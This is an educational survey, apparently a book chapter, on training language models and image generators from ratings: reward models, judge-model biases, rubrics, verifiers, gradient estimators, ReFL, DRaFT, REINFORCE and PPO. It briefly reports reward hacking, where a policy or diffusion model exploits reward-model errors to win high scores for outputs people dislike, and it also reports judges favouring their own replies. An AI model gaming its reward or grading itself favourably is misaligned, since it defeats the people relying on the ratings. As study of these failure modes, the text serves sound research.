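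Developers set the zero point by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted all ratings so that replies written by their contractors averaged 0.

Averaging raters' choices hides disagreement between them. Suppose 100 people compare two replies about leaving a secure job to retrain as a nurse, and 70 have a settled preference for the cautious reply while 30 have a settled preference for the other. The loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that a rater chooses the cautious reply, which requires a rating difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The difference would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each chose the cautious reply with probability 0.7. An assistant trained to raise the rating will learn to give everyone the cautious reply, including the 30 people who prefer the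 other.

A single rating for each reply also cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. If a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The best fit gives all three replies the same rating and predicts an even split for each pair.

If all raters think one reply is very slightly better, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two ratings grows, so the ratings can end up showing a huge difference where raters saw a small one. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time, which kept every predicted probability at or below 0.95. For Llama 2, Meta tried to account for the strength of preferences by requiring a larger gap where raters had marked a larger difference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the idea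 in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

### The first experiments

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that already had a score, so they could hide the score during training and use it afterwards to check the result. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices while training a policy to get higher ratings from that model.

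On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons gave results close to those from training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, training on comparisons worked better than training the same algorithm on the true score, because raters gave credit for any progress toward overtaking another car. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so the differences between tasks may be partly luck.

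The researchers then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. It was enough that a person could recognise a good backflip, even though nobody had a formula for one or could have demonstrated one with the robot's body.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020, using 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

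"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested what a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters had learned. The model scored the original summary above a version with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time, so its scores depended on more than fluency. When people made small edits to improve summaries, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). But the model had learned to overvalue length. When the edits also made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

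In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to general requests, mostly ones that customers had sent to earlier models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 requests. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine replies gives 36 comparisons with much less effort than asking 36 separate questions. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from one request in the same step prevented the overfitting.

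The resulting assistants were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized version to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good replies. The designers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, so they asked contractors to put those first in the final evaluation. But they had asked contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking replies for training, so the training rankings did not quite match what the designers wanted.

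The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but the best possible accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of replies, two raters would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same agreement rate would limit accuracy to 73%. The real limit was somewhere in between, so the models may have had room to improve.

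### Reward models and judge models today

Collecting comparisons is expensive, so developers now often use an existing language model as the rater. This judge model receives written instructions, the request and one or more replies, and returns a score or a verdict. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs the judge to compare two replies impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, explain the comparison briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. Developers can change the standard by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons.

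*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of rater on the same 1,865 requests. In most of the test, the rater must pick the one right reply out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage scores for the highest-scoring reward model (an eight-billion-parameter model from Skywork) and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

| Domain | What the rater must find | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
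|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The reply without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | The reply that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | The reply that rightly helps or refuses | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | The reply that stays on the subject | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | All the right answers, without strong favourites | 81.2 | 81.1 |
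| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The judge was better at rating mathematics, perhaps because it could work through the problem before answering, while a reward model computes its score in one pass. The "Ties" domain tests requests with several right answers, which were also a problem for BLEU. If the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, a good rater should score every right answer above every wrong one and give similar scores to red and green.

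These tests have right answers, and accuracy drops when the choice is a matter of taste. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on replies that were equally correct and differed only in style, and the best model matched the stated preference in 69.97% of pairs. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' predictions with real users' choices, leaving out ties. The public model predicted the winner in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, while the proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. These figures are rough because they come from only 195 coding pairs and 120 mathematics pairs.

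High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model is good for training. Malik and colleagues found that results could be much worse when the reward model and the assistant came from different families of language model. The highest-scoring reward model would therefore be the wrong choice for some developers.

### Biases of judge models

A judge model's verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the replies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured this by showing judges each pair in both orders. When asked about overall quality, the judges picked whichever reply came first in both orders 16.4% of the time, and whichever came second 5.4% of the time. They gave the same verdict in both orders for only 70.3% of pairs. The judges preferred the first position for every criterion and language in the study.

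A reply's length also affects its rating. When people called a pair of replies a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. Both are small, older models, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

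Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own replies over other models' replies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly compromise the validity of an evaluation. Its size is less certain than that of position or length bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a range of 10–25% for favouring replies from the judge's own model family, compared with 5–15% for position bias and 10–20% for length bias. However, it describes these as "reported or expected" sizes from earlier work, and they are not measurements on a common scale.

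Position bias is the easiest to remove. A developer can have the judge compare the two replies in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. For self-preference, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a judge from a different model family. Length bias is harder to remove because a longer reply is sometimes better. A fixed length penalty would also lower the rating of a reply that needed the space.

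Replacing the judge with a reward model or with people would not remove all of these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models also favour longer replies, and that fake references and rich formatting sway human raters as well as language models. A reward model that rates one reply at a time avoids position bias, since the replies have no order.

### Rubrics

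A rubric replaces the general question of how good a reply is with a list of narrower questions about it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each request. A judge model marks each item as met (1) or not met (0), and the rating is the weighted share of items met:

rating = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is the mark for item j and w_j is its weight. The weight is 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

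Suppose someone describes worrying symptoms, and the rubric has four items:

| Item | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get urgent care | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains which symptoms are alarming | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids stating a diagnosis as certain | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Rating | | 2.2/2.9 ≈ 0.76 | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 |

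Reply A rightly gets the higher rating, but B loses only a tenth of a point more for leaving out the most important advice. Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and having it weigh the criteria itself to produce a single score from 1 to 10.

In one experiment, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical requests and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. All the rubric methods in this table used the single overall score.

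| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric improved on the plain score by 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric gained nearly 8, so not all of the improvement came from the list format. It seems that a model can write a useful rubric if it has a good answer to work from. The rubric also has to fit the request, since a fixed list of generic items, such as being concise, did worse.

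HealthBench favoured rubric training because it scores replies by rubric and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A model that learned to score well with that judge would also have scored higher on the test. These objections apply less to a separate experiment with science questions, where rubric training improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test with fixed answers, by up to 7% relative to training on the plain score.

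### Verifiers

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check the reply. It compares a final answer in mathematics with the known one, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns pass or fail. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with one item, marked by a program instead of a judge. A program and a judge can also rate the same reply. If a user asks for a polite complaint of under 200 words, the program can count the words and the judge can assess the politeness.

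*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiers need an answer that can be checked. They check only what they were built to check. A program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a solution may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that researchers have added rubric items that penalise faulty reasoning steps. It also describes a study in which using verifiers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

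Rating a whole solution as pass or fail raises the same credit assignment problem as in games, because the rating doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Lambert describes two kinds of learned rating that address this. An outcome reward model learns to predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct. In training, every token of a solution gets the same label, much as every position in a lost game counts as lost when λ is 1. A process reward model learns from a separate label for each step, usually correct, neutral or incorrect. These labels carry more information but take more work to produce, since someone or something must judge every step.

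### Karpathy's comparison with Go

In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that training on a reward model is a weak imitation of how AlphaGo learned. In his post *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagined training a Go program the way developers train assistants. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions and choose the one they preferred in each, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the program would play for high ratings. Karpathy thought this would not work well because the ratings would measure what looks good to people, which he called a "vibe check", while AlphaGo's objective was to win. He also expected that a program trained for long enough would find positions that the reward model mistakenly rated highly.

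The slotting move in backgammon supports his view. Experts preferred it before TD-Gammon, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would have rated it highest. They learned that they were wrong only from the results of games.

The two kinds of rating also differ in how developers can check them. Stockfish's developers can test a new network by having it play games. When an assistant gets higher ratings from its reward model, the usual check is to ask more people which replies they prefer. This can reveal that the reward model predicts its raters' preferences wrongly, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the raters share, such as trusting a confident but false answer.

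Karpathy accepted that training on human preferences improves assistants, partly because people can choose the best of several poems more easily than write one. But he said nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with a real objective in an open domain. He asked how anyone could objectively score a summary, an answer to a vague question about installing software, a joke, or a translation of Java code into Python.

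What rubrics and verifiers can check depends on the task. Code translation is the closest to Go, since a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, although readability remains a matter of judgement. For an installation question, a verifier can try the suggested commands on a clean computer if the user has described the problem well enough to reproduce it. For a summary, a rubric can list the facts it must include and the errors it must avoid. Each item takes less judgement than an overall preference, but people or models still have to choose the items and decide whether the summary meets them.

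Rubrics also suit medical and scientific questions, where experts largely agree on what a good answer must contain. They are of little use for rating the joke, because a rubric could require it to be short and original, and many jokes that meet both conditions make nobody laugh. They help only partly with advice about leaving a secure job. A rubric can check that the reply gets the cost of nursing training right, but how much weight to give security over ambition depends on the person asking.

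## Can the rating be differentiated, and with respect to what?

A rating can be differentiated with respect to the rater's weights or the output being rated. Training a policy depends on the derivative of the average rating with respect to the policy's parameters. One of these derivatives can exist without the others, but researchers often call a rating differentiable without saying which one they mean.

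### Three derivatives

The derivative with respect to the rater's weights shows how the rating of a fixed output would change if those weights changed. Developers use this derivative to train the rater, such as when they fit piece values to game results, train Stockfish's network, or train a reward model on comparisons.

The derivative with respect to the output shows how the rating would change if the rater stayed the same and the output changed slightly, for instance if one pixel of a picture became a little brighter.

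Training the policy requires the derivative of the expected rating with respect to the policy's parameters, which measures how the average rating would change if those parameters changed.

| Rating | Derivative with respect to the rater's weights? | Derivative with respect to the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess evaluation | Yes, if it is a weighted sum | No, because there is no position with 1.01 knights |
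| Neural chess evaluation | Yes | Only on paper, since inputs between two legal positions mean nothing |
| Game result | It has no weights | No |
| Reward model | Yes | Yes for an image; for text, only with respect to the numbers that represent each word |
| Judge model that answers in words | Yes for the probability of a verdict, no for the verdict itself | No for the verdict |
| Verifier | It has no weights | No, or zero almost everywhere |

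In all six rows, the expected rating can be differentiated with respect to the policy's parameters, as long as the policy chooses at random with probabilities that vary smoothly with those parameters. Training can therefore use even a verifier written in ordinary code, which has no derivative itself.

Stockfish needs only the derivative with respect to the rater's weights, because the rater is the network being trained. The engine finds its moves by search, which has no parameters to learn from the gradient. In an assistant, a language model writes the replies directly, so it has to be trained as well as the reward model.

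### Where the chain breaks

A program picks a reply by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, replies A, B and C have ratings of 1, 3 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program outputs A if u is below 0.5, B if u is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C if u is higher.

Suppose u is 0.62, so the output is B and the rating is 3. Raising B's raw score by 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.485, 0.321 and 0.194. With the same u, the output is still B and the rating is still 3. The derivative of the rating with respect to B's raw score is therefore zero, and so is the gradient that backpropagation computes. If u were 0.49, the same change would switch the output from A to B and the rating would jump from 1 to 3. Picking the highest-scoring chess move works the same way, since the choice stays the same until another move's score becomes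 the highest.

The expected rating is smooth because it averages over every value of u. Raising B's score by 0.1 changes the choice from A to B for 1.53% of the values, which raises the rating by 2 in each case, and from C to B for 0.61% of them, which raises it by 3. The average rating therefore rises from 1.4 to about 1.449. Raising B's score by half as much would change the choice for about half as many values, so the average changes gradually even though the rating for each value of u jumps.

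The expected rating is the earlier sum of ratings times probabilities. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for policies in general. The ratings are constants, so averaging their derivatives would give 0. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so only they need to be differentiated. The derivative of the expected rating with respect to B's raw score is 0.3 × (3 − 1.4) = 0.48, which is B's probability times the amount by which its rating exceeds the average.

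Outside such a small example, training has to estimate this derivative from a few samples. A score-function gradient does this by making highly rated samples more likely, using the rating but not its derivative. A pathwise gradient applies the chain rule through the rating and the output, so the output must change smoothly with the policy's parameters. Some researchers have tried to get a pathwise gradient for text by replacing the choice of a word with a blend of words.

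### Flat derivatives

A smooth output doesn't guarantee a useful pathwise gradient. Suppose a robot throws a ball and scores 1 if it lands past a line and 0 if it doesn't. The robot aims half a metre short of the line, and its throws vary with a standard deviation of one metre. About 31% of them succeed. Aiming one centimetre further would raise this by about 0.35 percentage points, so the robot should aim further. But moving any particular throw by a tiny amount almost never changes its score, so the derivative of that score is zero.

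Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analyse a step function like this one in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the gradient samples also have zero variance. Checking whether the samples agree would therefore not reveal that the estimate is wrong.

Smoothing the step can still leave most gradient estimates at zero. Suppose the score now rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last millimetre before the line. The derivative is 1,000 per metre within that millimetre and zero elsewhere, and only about one throw in 2,800 lands within it. Averaging the derivative over enough throws gives the correct gradient, but about 97% of batches of 100 throws would have no throw in that millimetre and give a gradient of zero. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It occurs in physics simulators, which often replace the sudden effects of friction and collisions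 with very steep but continuous ones.

A verifier's pass-or-fail score is also a step function. Even if every operation in the verifier's code had a derivative, the score would still be flat on both sides of the step.

### Erratic derivatives

Derivatives through a long simulation can become extremely large or extremely small. A simulator applies the same update hundreds of times, and the chain rule multiplies together one factor for each step. Over 400 steps, a small change that grows by 10% per step becomes about 4 × 10^16 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10% per step falls to about 5 × 10^−19 of its original size.

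Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a simulator that computes exact derivatives. The objective looked smooth once they averaged over the policy's random choices, but the gradient's variance grew exponentially with the length of the simulation. Training through all 400 steps failed, despite an extensive search for good settings. When they cut the chain of steps into short pieces, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only when the pieces were within a narrow range of intermediate lengths. PPO, a widely used algorithm based on score-function gradients, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

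A common remedy is to clip the gradient, or shrink it whenever it gets too large. Metz and colleagues found no clipping strength that worked for Ant. *PIPPS* (2019) suggests that clipping can fail because it limits only the size of each step, so the steps are still random if the gradient's direction has become random.

Whether pathwise or score-function gradients work better depends on the task. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another, with a spring to model the contact. Pathwise gradients worked better with a soft spring, and score-function gradients worked better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. They also derived an upper bound on the variance of the score-function gradient. The bound grows with the number of steps and the number of values the policy chooses at each step, but it doesn't depend on how large the simulator's derivatives are.

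Another option is to combine the score-function and pathwise estimates. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, weight each estimate by the other's share of the total variance. If the score-function estimate has a variance of 9 and the pathwise estimate a variance of 1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. If the two errors are unrelated, the mixture has a variance of 0.9, slightly lower than that of the pathwise estimate alone.

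They applied these weights separately at each time step, on versions of Ant and the one-legged Hopper with unusually stiff contacts. The mixture got the best results on both robots. On Hopper, the score-function gradient alone also beat the pathwise gradient alone. But weighting by variance failed on a simulated tennis task, where a paddle either hits the ball or misses it. We would expect this from the ball-throwing example, because a false estimate of zero with no variance gets all the weight. To fix this, they added a test that detects such jumps and switches to the score-function gradient. They didn't need the test on the standard robot tasks, so noise seems to have been the bigger problem there.

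### Image generators

An image generator can often use the pathwise gradient, because pixel values can change by any small amount. A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses the same network at every step to remove a little of it. The chain rule carries the gradient from the rating to the pixels, then back through the steps to the network's parameters.

To be differentiable, the rating has to come from a neural network. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a human preference isn't directly differentiable, but a network that predicts it is. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such a network on about 137,000 comparisons of images, with the same loss that developers use for reward models of text. On new prompts, it agreed with people's preferences only 65% of the time, though the annotators agreed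 with one another about as often. The derivative of the network's rating is exact, but the rating only roughly predicts what people prefer.

Their training method, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), repeats these steps for a diffusion model that uses 40 denoising steps:

1. Start from random noise and a written prompt, and pick a random stopping point among the last ten or so steps.
2. Run the model up to that point without keeping the information needed for derivatives.
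3. Run one more step and keep that information.
4. Jump straight to an estimate of the finished picture, and have the reward model rate it.
5. Backpropagate from the rating through the estimated picture and through that single step, and update the model's parameters.

ReFL also trains the model on ordinary captioned pictures, to keep it from fitting the reward model too closely.

The stopping point comes late because the reward model cannot rate early estimates reliably. In the first 15 steps, all the estimated pictures got low ratings. After that, the ratings of good and bad pictures began to separate, and by step 30 they generally distinguished the two. Xu and colleagues chose the stopping step at random because training through the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results.

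People preferred pictures from the ReFL version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to those from the original model 58.8% of the time on prompts from real users. Training on a dataset filtered by rating, which doesn't use the rating's derivative, reached 55.2%.

### DRaFT and the length of the chain

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) starts with the more obvious method, DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which generates the finished picture in 50 steps, rates it, and backpropagates through all 50. Storing every intermediate result would take a lot of memory, so DRaFT stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest during backpropagation. It also freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

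Sending the gradient back through all 50 steps worked worse than stopping it early. The gradients exploded as the chain got longer, as in the robot simulations, and clipping only partly helped. In a version called DRaFT-K, the model still runs all 50 steps to make the picture, but the gradient goes back through only the last K. When the team trained for an aesthetic score, results got worse as K rose above 10. K = 1 gave the best results for the computing time.

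Training on the last step also changes the earlier steps, because every step uses the same parameters. Clark and colleagues checked this by using the trained parameters for only part of the process, and found that the early steps mattered too.

Xu and colleagues rejected training through the last step alone, but Clark and colleagues found that it worked slightly better than ReFL. Neither team explains the difference. One possible reason is that DRaFT trains only a small set of added parameters, which may limit the damage from a noisy gradient. The two teams also used different settings and reward models.

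Another version, DRaFT-LV, computes additional gradients from each picture. It adds a little noise to the finished picture, removes the noise with the model, rates the result, and adds the new gradient to the first one. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as fast as DRaFT with K = 1, with roughly 10% more computation.

Clark and colleagues compared their approach with DDPO, a score-function algorithm that treats each denoising step as a random choice and uses the rating only as a number, without differentiating it. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion, with 45 animal names as prompts, to raise the score from an aesthetic predictor that rates pictures from 1 to 10. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 ratings. Clark and colleagues report that their approach maximised the score more than 200 times faster.

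Much of the gap probably comes from how much information the model gets from each rating. DDPO gets one number per picture, so it needs many pictures to find what raises the rating. Backpropagation computes how the rating would change with each of the 786,432 colour values in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The factor of 200 comes from one narrow task and one older model, though, so it may not apply to others. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which DDPO again failed to reach the aesthetic scores of ReFL and DRaFT.

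A fast rise in the score doesn't always mean a better picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) discusses how following the derivative can lead to images that people don't like but the reward model scores highly.

Some ratings can be rewritten to have a derivative. Clark and colleagues wanted pictures that compress well as JPEG files, but the usual JPEG software isn't differentiable. They built a differentiable version of JPEG compression and decompression, and rated each picture by how little it changed after both steps. The trained model produced simple pictures with plain backgrounds. The rewriting also changed the rating slightly, from file size to the detail lost in compression, a proxy that usually rises and falls with file size.

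### Continuous actions and a learned critic

A robot's motor can apply any torque within its range, so its output is continuous, like a pixel's value. But we usually can't differentiate the robot's progress with respect to torque, because progress also depends on how the physical world responds, and we can't backpropagate through a real floor.

A critic can supply an approximate derivative. It is a value function that takes both the situation s and the action a, and predicts the total future reward, written Q(s, a). Because the critic is a neural network, it has a derivative with respect to the action, even if the real outcome doesn't. In 2014 David Silver and colleagues published the deterministic policy gradient, which uses this derivative to train a policy that always takes the same action a = μ(s) in a given situation:

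gradient = average over situations of (dQ/da) × (dμ/dθ)

Suppose the critic predicts that reward would rise by 2 for each extra unit of torque, and torque rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in one of the policy's parameters. The derivative for that parameter is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so training increases the parameter. The method first trains the critic on observed rewards, using the derivative with respect to the critic's weights. It then uses the derivative with respect to the action to estimate the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Kang and colleagues train image generators with a formula of the same form, in which the action is the slightly less noisy picture.

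Training fits the critic's predictions but not their slopes, so a critic can predict the reward almost correctly for every action it has seen and still be wrong about which way to change an action to increase it.

Stochastic value gradients extend the idea to policies whose actions are partly random. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015) treats the randomness as an external input. The action becomes a = μ(s) + σε, where ε is random noise and σ sets its size. With ε held fixed, the torque changes smoothly with the parameters, so the chain rule applies. Holding u fixed did not help in the example with three replies, because changing the parameters left the reply the same until it switched abruptly to another.

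Heess and colleagues describe methods that range from relying entirely on a critic to relying entirely on a learned model of how the world responds. A learned model makes small errors that add up over a long imagined sequence, so the researchers compute derivatives along sequences that really happened. The version they single out, SVG(1), learns a model, a critic and a policy at the same time. It uses the model for one step and the critic for everything after that.

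A critic can also shorten the chain in a differentiable simulator. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, divides a long task into segments and backpropagates only within each one. The critic rates the state the robot has reached at the end of a segment, and the derivative of that rating stands in for everything that happens later. This avoids the long product of factors that ruined training on Ant, but it depends on a good critic. Deng found that training with the critic collapsed when the segments were short. Replacing the critic's prediction with the rewards observed later worked better, even though those rewards are fixed numbers with no derivative to pass back.

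A critic can rate a chess move or a word as well as it can rate a torque. But the derivative of its rating at one move only describes how the rating would change if the move changed slightly, and the next available move may be completely different.

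## How can a model be trained on a rating that cannot be differentiated?

When a rating has no derivative, the usual way to train a policy is with the score-function gradient. Suppose π(y) is the policy's probability of giving reply y, and r(y) is the reply's rating. Since only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, the gradient of the expected rating J is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can add up 10^470 terms, but a small rearrangement turns the sum into an average. Since ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇ln π(y):

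∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

Each term is now weighted by π(y), the probability that the policy gives that reply. So averaging r(y) ∇ln π(y) over replies sampled from the policy gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The rating only multiplies ∇ln π(y), so it can come from a neural network, a person, a test program or the result of a finished game. That gradient is the direction in which imitation training would move the parameters if y were the label. In effect, REINFORCE trains the model to imitate its own replies, more strongly when the rating is higher, and pushes it away from replies with negative ratings.

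### Baselines

In the example with three replies, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their ratings are 1, 3 and 0. If the policy samples A, the derivative of ln π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to A's raw score, −0.3 with respect to B's and −0.2 with respect to C's. Multiplying these by A's rating gives the first estimate in the table. The estimates in the last column use the rating minus the expected rating of 1.4 instead.

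| Sampled reply | Probability | Estimate for A, B, C | Estimate after subtracting 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.20, 0.12, 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.5, 2.1, −0.6 | −0.80, 1.12, −0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.42, −1.12 |
| Average | | −0.20, 0.48, −0.28 | −0.20, 0.48, −0.28 |

Both averages equal the exact gradient, but the individual estimates differ a lot. Without the subtraction, half of all samples raise A's score, although A is worse than the policy's average reply, and sampling C, the worst reply, changes nothing. After the subtraction, every sample moves B's score in the right direction. The variance of B's estimate drops from 1.14 to 0.19, so estimating B's derivative equally well takes about a sixth as many samples.

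The number subtracted is a baseline, and the rating minus the baseline is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for each token of a reply. The baseline can depend on the request and the words so far, but not on the word the policy is about to choose.

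### One rating for many choices

Because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, its single rating multiplies the gradient for every token. If an otherwise excellent reply contains one false sentence, training makes that sentence more likely too. Over many samples, this should correct itself, because replies without the false sentence get higher ratings. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the gradient is right on average even if some tokens deserve more credit than others, as long as the reply's rating is the sum of the tokens' unknown contributions. But the proof doesn't limit how many samples the correction takes.

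DeepMind used the same method in 2016 to train AlphaGo on game results, with moves in place of tokens. The network played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions, so that it would not learn to beat just one opponent. Every move in a lost game became less likely, including the good ones, yet the resulting network still beat the imitation network in 80% of games. The full program, however, played better when its search used the weaker imitation network to suggest moves. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on results favours a single best one.

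### PPO and its critic

Generating replies often takes more computation than the gradient updates, according to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), so developers want to use each batch of replies for several updates. After the first update, however, the replies come from an outdated policy. Developers can correct for this by multiplying each advantage by ρ, the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies differ greatly.

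Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the incentive to move far. It maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and clip replaces ρ with the nearest number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2. Reply B has an advantage of 1.6 and had a probability of 0.3. Once its probability passes 0.36, the expression stops rising and its derivative is zero. Reply C, with an advantage of −1.4, gets no further push once its probability drops from 0.2 to below 0.16. If an update moves a probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the derivative, so training can still correct the mistake.

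For language models, PPO usually applies this formula to each token and takes the baseline from a critic, which predicts the final rating from the request and the words so far. The critic takes a lot of memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model, which is a copy of the policy from before this training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory for a 70-billion-parameter policy at 140 gigabytes, and a separate critic of the same size doubles that. It also says that predicting the rating of an unfinished reply is very hard, and that a wrong prediction can send the update in the wrong direction.

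### The KL penalty

The reference model keeps the policy from changing too much. Training maximises the expected rating minus a penalty:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. Because the rating needs no derivative, developers can include the penalty in it by replacing r(y) with r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

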